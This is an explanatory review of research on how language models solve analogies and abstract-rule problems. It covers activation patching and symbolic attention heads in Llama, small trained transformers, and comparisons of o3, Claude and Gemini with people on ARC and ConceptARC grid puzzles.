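A model can complete an analogy correctly by using the shared relation or by using a shortcut, so some researchers study what the model computes before it answers. They need the model's parameters, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish for GPT-4 or Claude. Most of this work therefore uses open models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, or small networks that the researchers train themselves.

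A model given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" should answer "dirty". To find out whether the model's internal values represent the relation between the words in each pair, here that they are opposites, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes those values as input, to tell prompts about opposites from prompts about categories ("apple → fruit"). Even if the probe works on new prompts, it may be detecting some other difference between the two kinds of prompt. Its success also doesn't show that the model uses the relation to produce its answer.

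*Activation patching* tests what information a model uses. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) illustrates it with the prompt above and a corrupted version, "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", whose first two pairs no longer share a relation. The researchers run the model on the intact prompt and save its internal values. They then run it on the corrupted prompt, but replace the values in one part of the model with the saved ones. If this makes "dirty" much more likely, that part carries information about the relation and the rest of the model uses it.

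Researchers usually overwrite the output of an *attention head*. Each layer has many heads that run in parallel, each with its own attention weights, so one head might gather information from the previous word while another gathers it from an earlier word that matches. Researchers can also *ablate* a head, or remove its output, to test whether the model still works without it.

### Following a rule through Llama 3

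In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues used these methods on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The model had to continue ABA and ABB patterns, which seven-month-old babies can detect in syllables. Each prompt had two complete examples and an unfinished third, made of random English tokens. An ABA prompt might be "lamp river lamp, stone cloud stone, fork tiger", which the model should complete with "fork". The examples shared no tokens, so associations between particular words could not help. Llama got 95 per cent of 2,000 prompts right.

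Yang and colleagues found three kinds of head that work in sequence:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in the early layers, act at the last word of each complete example. At the second "lamp", they attend to the first "lamp" because the two match. What they pass on is mainly the position of the matching word, not the word itself, so their output amounts to "same as the first item". This is role A. In "river lamp lamp", the last "lamp" would get role B.
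2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last items of the two complete examples, both of which have role A, and predict that the next item will be an A too.
3. *Retrieval heads*, in the later layers, turn the role back into a word. They attend to the A of the unfinished example, "fork", and copy it to the output.

Language models also have ordinary *induction heads*, which repeat sequences literally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, gives the example ABCAB, where the head attends to the C after the first B, which lets the model predict another C. An ordinary induction head can't solve the problem with the fork, because "tiger" hasn't appeared before. Yang and colleagues scored every head in Llama on both behaviours and found almost no correlation (0.13), so the two mechanisms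 mostly use different heads.

The evidence that the heads carry roles comes from a carefully chosen pair of prompts:

| Rule | Complete examples | Unfinished example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | lamp river lamp, stone cloud stone | fork tiger | fork |
| ABB | river lamp lamp, cloud stone stone | tiger fork | fork |

The answer to both prompts is "fork", but it is an A in the ABA prompt and a B in the ABB prompt. Suppose we copy a head's output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the head carries the word "fork", the answer should not change. If it carries the role B, the model should answer with the second word of the ABA prompt's unfinished example, "tiger", which is wrong for both prompts. Copying the outputs of the symbol abstraction heads and the symbolic induction heads pushed the model towards "tiger".

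Each head's score is the amount by which patching it raises the model's raw score for "tiger" relative to "fork". If "tiger" was 4 points below "fork" before the patch and 1 point above it afterwards, the head scores 5. To find the retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues used two ABA prompts that differed only in the order of "fork" and "tiger" at the end, so that copying a word would change the answer but copying a role would not.

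They also ablated the highest-scoring heads of each kind, one after another, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they ablated the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers instead, the probability didn't fall to zero until almost all the heads were gone.

This is strong evidence against the idea that Llama can only reproduce text similar to its training data, because hardly any of these random combinations can have appeared in that data. The symbol abstraction heads also do roughly what a relational bottleneck does, although nobody designed them to. But the roles are not fully abstract, because the heads' outputs still contain some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why models reason better about some subjects than others. They calculated the patching scores from only 20 prompts, all of which Llama had answered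 correctly, so the scores can't explain its mistakes.

The published version of the paper extends the tests to 13 models and adds letter-string and verbal analogies. It reports the same mechanisms in three model families, with less clear results for GPT-2, a much older model that also did poorly on the task.

In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel traced the three stages in three model families while varying the number of examples in the prompt. With one example, accuracy was 17 per cent, but copying in internal values from runs with more examples raised it to 88 per cent. The later stages must therefore have worked already, but received too weak a signal from a single example. A model can thus score low on a new kind of problem because it has the necessary mechanism but doesn't use it.

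### Learning the rule or learning the words

Llama's training data is too large and too poorly documented to show why these heads developed. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, instead trained small networks from scratch and controlled all the training data. Most of the networks used the GPT-2 Small architecture. Each prompt had a complete example followed by an unfinished one, such as "lamp river lamp fork tiger".

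Symbol abstraction heads developed in these networks, but the other two kinds didn't. The networks stored the two new words in separate parts of a vector, according to their roles, and later layers moved the right one to where the output is read. Li and Webb showed this partly with a probe, using prompts that ended in the same two words in either order. They trained the probe on ABA prompts to pick out the right answer, which is always the first of the two, and then applied it to ABB prompts, where the right answer is the second. In the first five of the 12 layers the probe always picked the first word, and in the last five it always picked the right answer. The early layers therefore represent a word's role, and the late layers represent whether it is the answer.

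To measure how abstractly a network represents the rule, Li and Webb swapped one rule for the other inside it. They averaged the internal values at the third word over 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts made of the same words. Then, for a new ABA prompt, they changed the vector z at that position in every layer:

z → z − (ABA average) + (ABB average)

For ABB prompts they did the reverse. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts on which the network then gives the other rule's answer. For "lamp river lamp fork tiger", a flip means answering "tiger" instead of "fork", although the prompt is the same. The method applies the arithmetic of "king − man + woman" to rules instead of words. It works reliably only if the network represents a rule in much the same way regardless of the words. A low flip rate is harder to interpret, because the network may represent the rule at another position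 or in a form that adding a vector doesn't change.

The flip rate rose with the diversity of the training data in four respects:

| What varied | Less diverse | Flip rate | More diverse | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Words in the vocabulary | 100 | 5% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of words that only ever have one role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |

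The networks with 200 examples memorised them and failed on new prompts. The network with 100 words solved new prompts but had a flip rate of only 5 per cent, so its right answers apparently came from statistics about particular words. The two rules were three-word patterns, while the ten were five-word patterns such as ABABA and ABCBA, and this difference in length may account for some of the rise from 5 to 95 per cent.

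Li and Webb measured these rates when a network first reached 95 per cent accuracy. When they kept training the networks with small vocabularies, the flip rate rose sharply, long after accuracy had levelled off. So a small vocabulary delayed the abstract solution but didn't prevent it. A much smaller network, with about half a million parameters instead of 86 million, had a flip rate of 96 per cent as soon as it could do the task with 50 words, while the larger network was still at 0. Li and Webb think the small network had no room for the statistical solution.

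### Swapping the roles

The last row of the table comes from an experiment that shows how an ordinary test can miss a shortcut. Suppose that in training "lamp" and "fork" are always A, and "river" and "tiger" are always B. A network can then learn that whenever the third word is "lamp", the answer is the first of the two new words, so it doesn't have to compare "lamp" with anything.

Li and Webb's *reversed-role test* swaps the two groups of words but keeps the rules. In "river lamp lamp tiger fork", the pattern is ABB and the answer is "fork". The shortcut gives "tiger", because the third word is "lamp". Even when every word had a fixed role in training, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words scored close to 100 per cent on ordinary test prompts, but they failed the reversed-role test. With 10,000 words, networks passed both tests however many words had fixed roles, presumably because the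 rule was easier to learn than the role of every word.

Like the shuffled alphabets, this test keeps the rule but breaks familiar associations. Here, though, the researchers know exactly what the network's training data contained, so they can attribute a failure to those associations with much more confidence.

Li and Webb then tested which features of the transformer design were necessary. They removed or replaced three features that seemed useful for handling symbols, one at a time, and the flip rate stayed between about 90 and 100 per cent. They also trained a plain network with no attention, which receives the whole prompt as one long vector. It needed about twice as many training steps as the transformers to learn the task, but it reached a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five runs and failed the reversed-role test under the same conditions as they did.

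The results were similar for a second task, in which the network had to remember which attribute belongs to which person. For example, given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network should output "tall". Li and Webb conclude that the diversity of the data, not the design of the network, is the main reason that symbolic mechanisms develop.

Their evidence supports this for simple rules and plentiful data. It doesn't make designs such as the relational bottleneck pointless, because those designs were attractive mainly for learning from very few examples, and Li and Webb's networks needed tens of thousands. The flip rate shows only that two networks respond the same way to the same change. We still don't know how the network without attention represents the roles.

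### Mapping one domain onto another

In ABA patterns the only relation is sameness, and the layout of the prompt already shows which items correspond. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, gave small transformers a task closer to Gentner's idea of mapping. The training data describes two domains that contain different entities but have the same pattern of relations. The entities and relations are meaningless tokens, but we can picture them as the solar system and the atom. There are three kinds of fact:

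- Single facts link two entities, as in "sun attracts planet".
- Two-step facts chain two relations. If Alice is Bob's mother and Bob is Carol's father, then following "mother of" and "father of" from Alice leads to Carol.
- Correspondences link the domains, as in "sun *f* nucleus", where *f* is a special token that means "corresponds to".

Minegishi and colleagues held back a tenth of the two-step facts and a tenth of the correspondences from training, then tested the network on them. To complete "planet *f*" without having seen the answer, the network has to use the match between the planet's relations and the electron's.

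In the standard version each domain has ten entities, so holding back a tenth of the correspondences leaves only one to work out. In principle the network could find it by elimination, because only one entity in the second domain lacks a partner. But the relations seem to matter, because the network failed when they came from a set of 100 instead of 10,000. Elimination would have worked equally well with the smaller set, but having fewer relations makes it harder to tell entities apart by their roles.

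The network learned in three stages. It memorised the training facts, then became able to combine two facts it hadn't seen together, and only later solved the analogies. Just before it did, the vectors of the two domains had moved into similar arrangements. Suppose the sun is at (1, 2), the planet at (4, 1), the nucleus at (1, 5) and the electron at (4, 4). The atom is then a copy of the solar system shifted by (0, 3). If the vector for *f* is (0, 3), adding it to the planet gives the electron:

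vector(planet) + vector(*f*) ≈ vector(electron)

The network learned to do this addition through attention, whereas a programmer had specified the arithmetic for the early word vectors. Minegishi and colleagues tracked the arrangement with a measure called *Dirichlet energy*, here the sum of the squared distances between all the entities and their counterparts. This sum fell before the network began to solve analogies. They also checked that the step from an entity to its counterpart pointed increasingly in the direction of *f*.

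The network's ability to solve analogies was much more fragile than its ability to infer two-step facts. When Minegishi and colleagues removed many of the single facts, the network could still combine the remaining ones but no longer solved the analogies. It also did steadily worse on analogies as they replaced more of the second domain's relations with random ones. In one setting, with 1,000 relations, it learned to solve the analogies but gradually lost the ability with further training.

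Larger networks were better at combining facts but not consistently better at analogies. Networks with vectors of 64 numbers almost never solved the analogies, those with 128 or 256 often did, and those with 512 did so less often. Networks with more layers also did worse at first, but Minegishi and colleagues found that this was largely because of an unsuitable learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. The deeper networks did well with a better rate. The drop at 512 might have a similar explanation, so these results are not good evidence that larger language models should be worse at analogies.

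Minegishi and colleagues also looked for the same process in Google's Gemma 2 models, using a miniature version of the task. In this version, entity 1 has relation *a* to entity 2 and relation *b* to entity 3, while entity 6 has relation *a* to entity 4 and relation *b* to entity 7. The model has to find which entity corresponds to 3 if 1 corresponds to 6. The smaller model gave the correct answer, 7, a probability of 74 per cent. As the prompt passed through the later layers, the vectors of corresponding entities moved closer together and the right answer became more likely. The same happened with analogy questions in ordinary language.

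However, the prompt's format mattered a great deal. Each entity was written as a numbered tag in angle brackets. When Minegishi and colleagues replaced the tags with bare numbers, the probability of the right answer fell to 9 per cent and 6 became more likely, even though the relations were the same. They also acknowledge that the evidence about the mechanism is mostly correlational. They didn't patch the vectors to test whether the alignment causes the right answer.

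### Encoding a relation and applying it

A model can fail to complete "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to" because it doesn't identify the relation "written by", or because it identifies the relation but doesn't apply it to *1984*. *The Curious Case of Analogies* tries to separate these failures in Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

The researchers kept a question only if the model could name both authors when asked directly, so a wrong answer couldn't come from missing knowledge. They also dropped a question if the model still completed "*1984* is to" with "George Orwell" when the prompt left out Austen. This removes the shortcut that lets a child say "chicken coop" without thinking about dogs and doghouses. For each model, they then took 500 questions it answered correctly and 500 it got wrong.

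One experiment tested where the relevant information was by stopping the end of the prompt from attending to particular earlier words. Blocking *Persuasion* made little difference, but blocking "Jane Austen" or *1984* made performance much worse. The model had apparently gathered what it needed about the first pair at the words "Jane Austen".

They then inserted the internal values for these words into a different prompt designed to make the model describe them. The descriptions included facts about Austen and *1984* roughly as often when the model had answered the question incorrectly as when it had answered correctly, but they included the relation itself much less often when the answer was wrong.

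If the model hasn't worked out the relation, a clearer first pair should help. The researchers took questions that a model had got wrong and replaced the first pair with a pair from a question it had got right about the same relation. For questions it still got wrong, they tried patching. They copied the internal values for the second term, such as "Jane Austen", to the position of the word "as", which links the two halves of the analogy.

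| Model | Errors fixed by a new first pair | Remaining errors fixed by patching | Fixed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 32.3% | 25.9% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.6% | 30.5% | 55.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 38.4% | 38.1% | 61.9% |

The patch uses only information the model had already computed from the prompt. When the patch works, the relation was probably present but hadn't reached the place where it was needed. By contrast, people mainly have trouble finding the relation, according to *The Curious Case of Analogies*, and can apply it fairly easily once they have it.

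The exact percentages deserve some caution. The experiment covers only three relations: author, composer and official language. The researchers tried copying from every layer to every layer and reported the combination that fixed the most errors, so the patch looks somewhat better than it would have with a combination chosen in advance. Between 38 and 50 per cent of the errors persisted under both repairs, so either these two explanations don't account for all the failures or the repairs were too crude.

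### Alignment between stories

The same paper examines story analogies using the StoryAnalogy questions. The researchers kept only two answer choices for each question, the analogous story and the wrong answer with similar nouns. They counted a response as correct only if the model chose the analogous story with the choices in either order.

The researchers first trained probes to tell whether a pair of stories was analogous or merely similar in wording. In layers 20 to 30, the probes were right 82.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers took this as a sign that the model represents analogical structure. But the wrong answers share nouns with the source story by design, and the analogous stories mostly don't. A probe could therefore do well by choosing the story with fewer shared nouns, just as a program could succeed on the hardest proverb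 questions by choosing the less similar story.

A second measure, the *mutual alignment score*, avoids this problem. For each token in one story, the researchers found the token in the other story with the most similar internal vector. Two tokens count as aligned if each is the other's best match. The score is the number of aligned pairs divided by the number of tokens in the shorter story. In one pair of stories, "water" aligned with "air" and "house" with "lungs".

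When the model answered correctly, the source story was more closely aligned with the analogous story than with the one that shared its nouns, especially in the middle layers. When it answered incorrectly, the reverse was true in most layers. This is better evidence than the probe, because shared nouns should raise the score for the wrong story. The alignment also resembles the mapping in structure-mapping theory, in which each part of the source pairs with at most one part of the target. But the score compares tokens, not relations, and would be just as high if "water" matched "air" for reasons unrelated to the plot. The researchers also didn't change the alignment to see whether the answer changed with it.

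### The same relation in another format

If a model has an abstract representation of "opposite", that representation should be much the same in English, in French and in a multiple-choice question. Opiełka and colleagues tested this in two Llama 3.1 models. They looked for attention heads that gave similar outputs for the same relation across formats, then added up the outputs of the best three to get what they call a *concept vector*.

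The method worked fairly well for relations between words, such as opposites and categories. Concept vectors for the same relation had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions. Sometimes the vector represented the right relation even though the model's answer was wrong, which fits the finding that models can encode a relation without applying it.

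The method failed for "previous" and "next". Opiełka and colleagues scored each head by how well its outputs grouped prompts by relation, with 1 as a perfect score. The best head scored 0.75 for the relations between words, but no head scored above 0.16 for "previous" and "next". Yet the larger model correctly answered 98 per cent of questions about familiar sequences, such as the days of the week. It seems to handle "the day after Monday" and "the letter after c" without a common representation of "next".

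This may help to explain why models have trouble with unfamiliar alphabets. On Lewis and Mitchell's letter strings, the same model got 35 per cent right in the ordinary alphabet, 10 per cent when two letters had moved, and none when ten or more had. There were only 20 prompts for each alphabet, so 35 per cent is just seven right answers. The method also detects only representations that are similar vectors, and the model might represent "next" in a more complicated way. Still, the contrast with the ABA patterns gives some support to this explanation. Those patterns require only judging whether two items are the same, which GPT-3 and GPT-4 also did well with unfamiliar symbols.

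In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, a follow-up on seven relations and four models, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether the attention heads that encode a relation in every format also produce the answer. They ranked every head by how consistently it encoded the relation across formats, and again by how much patching it restored the right answer. The top 20 heads in the two rankings never had more than four in common.

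In one example, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 a prompt that mixed opposites with French translations and ended in "salty", so that both "sweet" and a French word were reasonable answers. They then added a vector taken from multiple-choice questions about opposites. When the vector came from the heads that encode the relation consistently, the probability of "sweet" rose by 35 percentage points. When it came from the heads that drive the answer, it mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points, because those heads had mixed the relation with the format of the multiple-choice questions, whose answers started with a bracket.

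This result bears on the symbolic heads because Yang and colleagues report that their symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that others had identified as driving the answer in such tasks (the correlation is 0.82). Their ABA and ABB prompts varied the words but always had the same layout. The heads may therefore be abstract enough to work for any words but still depend on how the problem is presented. Such a mechanism would handle new symbols in a matrix but could still fail when the blank moves, as GPT-4 did. Nobody can check this in GPT-4 without its parameters, and it isn't certain that heads identified on ABA patterns behave like those identified on opposites.

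### From toy rules to rich analogies

The experiments with simple rules show that neural networks can learn to represent a role separately from the thing that fills it, and can use that representation to answer correctly. Whether a model does so on a particular problem depends on its training data and the problem's format, so finding symbolic heads in one task is only weak evidence that the model relies on them in another.

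Rich analogies also require steps that these tasks leave out. Someone who compares the atom to the solar system has to ignore the sun's temperature and carry over its mass. The ABA task has no irrelevant relation to ignore. In Minegishi and colleagues' task, the two domains match in every relation, and a special token signals that the network should map one onto the other. Without the token, the network still learned to solve analogies but was less accurate. The questions about authors are closer to ordinary language, but each has only one relation to find.

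The story experiments most resemble the fortress and the tumour, but they have the weakest causal evidence, because a story has no single token where researchers could swap one role for another. Researchers could still use patching to test for systematicity, the preference for relations that belong to a connected system. They could write two versions of a source story, making a certain fact part of the main causal chain in the first and incidental in the second. If a model carries the fact over to the target only in the first version, they could copy the internal values for the fact from one version to the other and see whether this makes the inference appear or disappear.

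## Do models that solve grid puzzles use the abstractions people use?

Outsiders can ask models such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude to state the rule they used, though they can't change the models' internal values. Researchers have done this with coloured-grid puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019. When o3 received the puzzles as numbers, it solved slightly more of them than people did, but relied more often on rules the designers hadn't intended. When models received the puzzles as pictures, they often found the intended rule but produced the wrong grid.

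An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, typically three. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns an input grid into an output grid. The solver must then produce the output for a new input grid. Each puzzle is therefore an analogical equation: the first input is to the first output as the new input is to x. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that every puzzle follows a different rule, so that nobody can prepare for it. Solving the puzzles requires only ideas that children have by about age four, such as what an object is, simple geometry and small numbers.

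Reasoning models now solve most of the original puzzles. But a shortcut may be enough to solve any one of them, so Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, wrote ten easier puzzles for each of 16 concepts, with three test inputs per puzzle, or 480 in all. For the concept "same and different", one puzzle keeps only the objects that have the same shape, while another keeps only the lines that run in the same direction. A solver that can do all ten puzzles probably has a general idea of sameness. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, later divided the concepts into two groups of eight:

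| Concepts that determine what to change | Concepts that determine how to change it |
|---|---|
| Above and below | Clean up |
| Centre | Complete shape |
| Filled and not filled | Copy |
| Horizontal and vertical | Count |
| Inside and outside | Extend to boundary |
| Same and different | Extract objects |
| Top and bottom (height in the grid) | Move to boundary |
| Top and bottom (layers in a stack) | Order |

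People in the 2023 study averaged about 91 per cent with three attempts at each input, while GPT-4 averaged 19 per cent. A program that searched through combinations of 142 handwritten grid operations averaged 51 per cent, although its designer had not tried to give it any of these concepts. Some people's wrong answers showed competence that the scores did not reflect. For example, one person copied an object to the right place but deleted the original.

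### A rule that depends on the colour code

Language models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit for each colour, and o3 sometimes relied on those digits, as Claude did in the puzzle about the middle cell. In one puzzle about above and below, a few cells differ in colour from the rest of the shape, and their colour spreads upwards. Beger and colleagues report that o3 instead spread the colour with the largest digit upwards. This rule fit both demonstrations because the colour of those few cells happened to have the larger digit.

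The table shows a simplified version, in which 1 is blue and 2 is red. The demonstration has one red cell in a blue block. The new input swaps the colours.

| | Demonstration input | Demonstration output | New input | Output by the intended rule | Output by o3's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 2 1 | 2 2 2 | 2 1 2 | 2 2 2 |
| Row 2 | 1 1 1 | 1 2 1 | 2 2 2 | 2 1 2 | 2 2 2 |
| Row 3 | 1 2 1 | 1 2 1 | 2 1 2 | 2 1 2 | 2 2 2 |
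| Row 4 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 2 2 2 | 2 2 2 | 2 2 2 |

Both rules fit the demonstration. On the new input, the intended rule extends the blue cell to the top of the block. Under o3's rule, red spreads instead and covers the blue cell. Someone who saw only coloured squares could not have come up with o3's rule, because colours have no numerical order.

### Right grids and intended rules

In a study last revised in October 2026, Beger and colleagues tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 480 inputs. Each model had one attempt at each and had to give a rule as well as a grid. Given the puzzles as text, o3 got 77.1 per cent of the grids right, Gemini 66.0 per cent and Claude 60.2 per cent. People got 73 per cent right on their first attempt.

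The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into three classes: correct and intended, correct but unintended, and incorrect. The models whose rules they sorted could also write and run Python code, which left o3's accuracy on text almost unchanged at 75.6 per cent. Sorting the rules required some judgement, and when four of the researchers independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs agreed on about 85 per cent of them on average. The table covers only correct grids, because the 2023 study did not collect people's rules for incorrect ones.

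| Rules behind right grids | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
| o3, text | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |

About 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. An incorrect rule can produce the correct grid by luck. In one puzzle, the only two plausible outputs were a cyan line along the top or one down the right-hand side, so a solver that had missed the rule would still be correct about half the time.

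People also used words such as "object", "shape" and "line" more often in their rules, while the models more often used "cell", "row" and "value". Beger and colleagues call this comparison preliminary because they chose the words after reading the rules.

### Is the comparison fair?

The unclassified rules are a serious weakness in the comparison. Nearly a fifth of people's explanations for right answers were missing or too unclear to judge. Excluding them raises people's share of unintended or incorrect rules from 7 to 9 per cent. If every answer without a clear explanation was based on an unintended or incorrect rule, the share would be 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, since people often understand a pattern without describing it well, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points. Moskvichev and colleagues had also excluded 55 of their 482 original participants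 for giving empty or nonsensical explanations. If the later comparison kept those exclusions, it left out some of the people whose rules would have looked worst.

The inputs also differed, since people saw pictures while the models received numbers. Nobody has tested whether people given tables of digits would use the digits too. Beger and colleagues reply that they are questioning the inference from high scores to humanlike abstraction, which others have drawn from scores on the same digits. This reply supports their challenge to the inference, but it doesn't establish that models are more inclined to take shortcuts than people given the same input. The picture tests provide a partial check. When o3 got a grid right from a picture, its rule was unintended or incorrect 30 per cent of the time, about as often as with text. But o3 could use Python to turn the picture into numbers, so its task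 still differed somewhat from the human one.

A rule can also be unintended without being bad. In one puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to turn a magenta cell black if it touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. The designers wanted solvers to use the idea of being inside a shape, but "connected to the edge" is a reasonable definition of "outside" that a mathematician might prefer.

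Other unintended rules fail much more easily. In one puzzle, the solver must find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This often works, because the shapes on top hide part of the bottom one. It would fail if the top shape were a thin L, which fills little of its rectangle even when nothing covers it.

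Of o3's wrong answers on text, 52.1 per cent came with a rule that was correct for the demonstrations but unintended. Together, the published percentages for right and wrong grids imply that o3 got the grid right about 96 per cent of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55 per cent of the time when it stated an unintended one. Some of this difference may arise because the intended rule is easier to find in easy puzzles. Still, the unintended rules were clearly not just rewordings of the intended ones.

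All of this assumes that the model used the rule it stated. In more than 90 per cent of cases, the rule matched the grid the model produced, even when the grid was wrong. This supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because a model could produce the grid some other way and then write a rule to fit it. The rules also varied between runs. When Beger and colleagues gave each model 48 of the inputs three times, its three rules fell into the same class for only 54 to 56 per cent of those inputs. A model that uses the colour code in one run may therefore find the intended rule in the next.

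### Pictures reverse the pattern

The models did far worse with pictures than with text. Without Python, o3's accuracy fell from 77.1 to 5.6 per cent. With Python, which let it use image-processing software, it reached 29.2 per cent. The next table compares right grids with intended rules across all 480 inputs. The figures for intended rules on text combine the published percentages for right and wrong grids.

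| With Python | Right grids, text | Intended rules, text | Right grids, pictures | Intended rules, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 58% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

When the puzzles were shown as pictures, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Gemini stated the intended rule for nearly one puzzle in four but produced the right grid for only about one in 17. Many of the errors were perceptual. The models misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours. Such errors affected about half of o3's answers and three-quarters of Gemini's.

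Accuracy is also a misleading way to compare models on text. O3 scored about 20 points higher than Claude, but the two stated the intended rule equally often. A few of Claude's grids were right but in the wrong format, and accepting them would raise its score to 59.2 per cent. The rest of o3's lead came largely from using unintended rules that happened to work and from applying its rules more reliably.

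The size of the answer also affects accuracy. When the puzzles were presented as text, o3 beat people on counting puzzles, by 80 to 61 per cent, but lost to them on clean-up puzzles, by 47 to 89 per cent. The answer to a counting puzzle is often a single short row. In a clean-up puzzle, the solver must remove stray cells and reproduce everything else, so one slip makes the whole grid wrong.

### Changing the digits

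Beger and colleagues ran a small experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, on the public test puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, as Chollet's original set is now called, and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. They replaced each of the ten digits with a symbol, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1, but kept the rules and the layout of the grids the same. They didn't test newer models on ConceptARC.

| GPT-5.2, two runs | Digits | Symbols |
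|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

They conclude that training on ARC puzzles has fitted models like GPT-5.2 too closely to the usual digits. Symbols can't be sorted by size or divided into odd and even, which would explain the drop if the model sometimes relied on those properties. But symbols might also be harder for the model to read in a grid. Shuffling the digits, so that red became 7 and blue became 4, would separate these explanations, because it would keep the familiar characters and change only which colour each digit represents.

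The result is more surprising because GPT-4 did about as well with symbols as with digits on Lewis and Mitchell's matrices. One possible reason for the difference is that those matrices were new, so no model could have got used to their digits in training, whereas the ARC puzzles have been public for years. GPT-5.2 still kept about four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score without the digits, so most of its success there doesn't depend on them.

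### Using a rule in more than one way

Someone who has understood a rule should be able to do more with it than fill in one grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested this on 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. For each puzzle, the model had to do five things in separate conversations:

- write a program that carries out the rule
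- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

The models got 63 to 89 per cent of the ordinary grids right, but passed all five tests on only 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles. The ranking also changed. Kimi K2.5 scored lowest on the ordinary grids, at 63.4 per cent, but passed all five tests on 38.6 per cent of the puzzles. That was nearly twice as many as MiniMax M2.5, which scored 72.9 per cent on the ordinary grids.

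Much of the drop comes from requiring a solver to pass all five tests. A solver that passes each test 85 per cent of the time, independently, will pass all five only 44 per cent of the time. To measure the effect of varying the tests, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. Five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, while five repeats of a single test did so in 20.2 per cent. Most of the failures would therefore have appeared under any repeated testing. Without the test of making up a new pair, the difference almost disappears, with failures in 15.0 per cent of trials using different tests and 14.4 per cent using repeats.

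Comparing the models' programs with their other answers is more informative. The researchers looked at cases in which a model had written a program that solved the puzzle's demonstrations and test input, but had failed another test. The failed answer agreed with the model's program only 21 per cent of the time, so the model usually hadn't failed because of a consistent misunderstanding of the rule. It could write the rule precisely in code and still break it when judging or inventing examples.

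On 50 new handmade puzzles, no model passed all five tests more than 8 per cent of the time. But nobody measured how often people pass all five. The designers checked only that at least one of two or three colleagues could solve each puzzle in the ordinary way.

### 1,600 new puzzles

ConceptARC has been online since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it. Mondorf and colleagues wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts by combining three parts. A *layout* arranges the objects, such as red dots inside and outside a yellow frame. A *selector* picks what to change, such as the dots inside the frame, and an *action* specifies the change, such as turning them green. If the selector picks objects above a line instead, a puzzle about inside and outside becomes one about above and below.

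They generated 100 puzzles per concept, each with three demonstrations and ten test inputs, and checked them all by hand. Someone who didn't know the intended concepts identified the right one for 96.75 per cent of the puzzles. The researchers tested only *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, and gave them the puzzles as text. The best, Qwen3.5-27B from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 63.48 per cent. Its results varied a great deal by concept:

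| Qwen3.5-27B | New puzzles | Original ConceptARC |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 83.3% | 97.8% |
| Extend to boundary | 80.7% | 94.4% |
| Above and below | 73.4% | 93.3% |
| Order | 40.3% | 73.3% |
| Same and different | 36.3% | 95.6% |
| Count | 33.3% | 91.1% |
| All 16 concepts | 63.5% | 86.7% |

Mondorf and colleagues judged the new puzzles to be no harder than the old ones, and suggested that some models may have seen the originals in training. But the format also changed. The answer to the original counting puzzles is usually a bar on its own, while the new ones require the solver to draw the bar over the input grid. No people took the new test, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity and how much from added difficulty.

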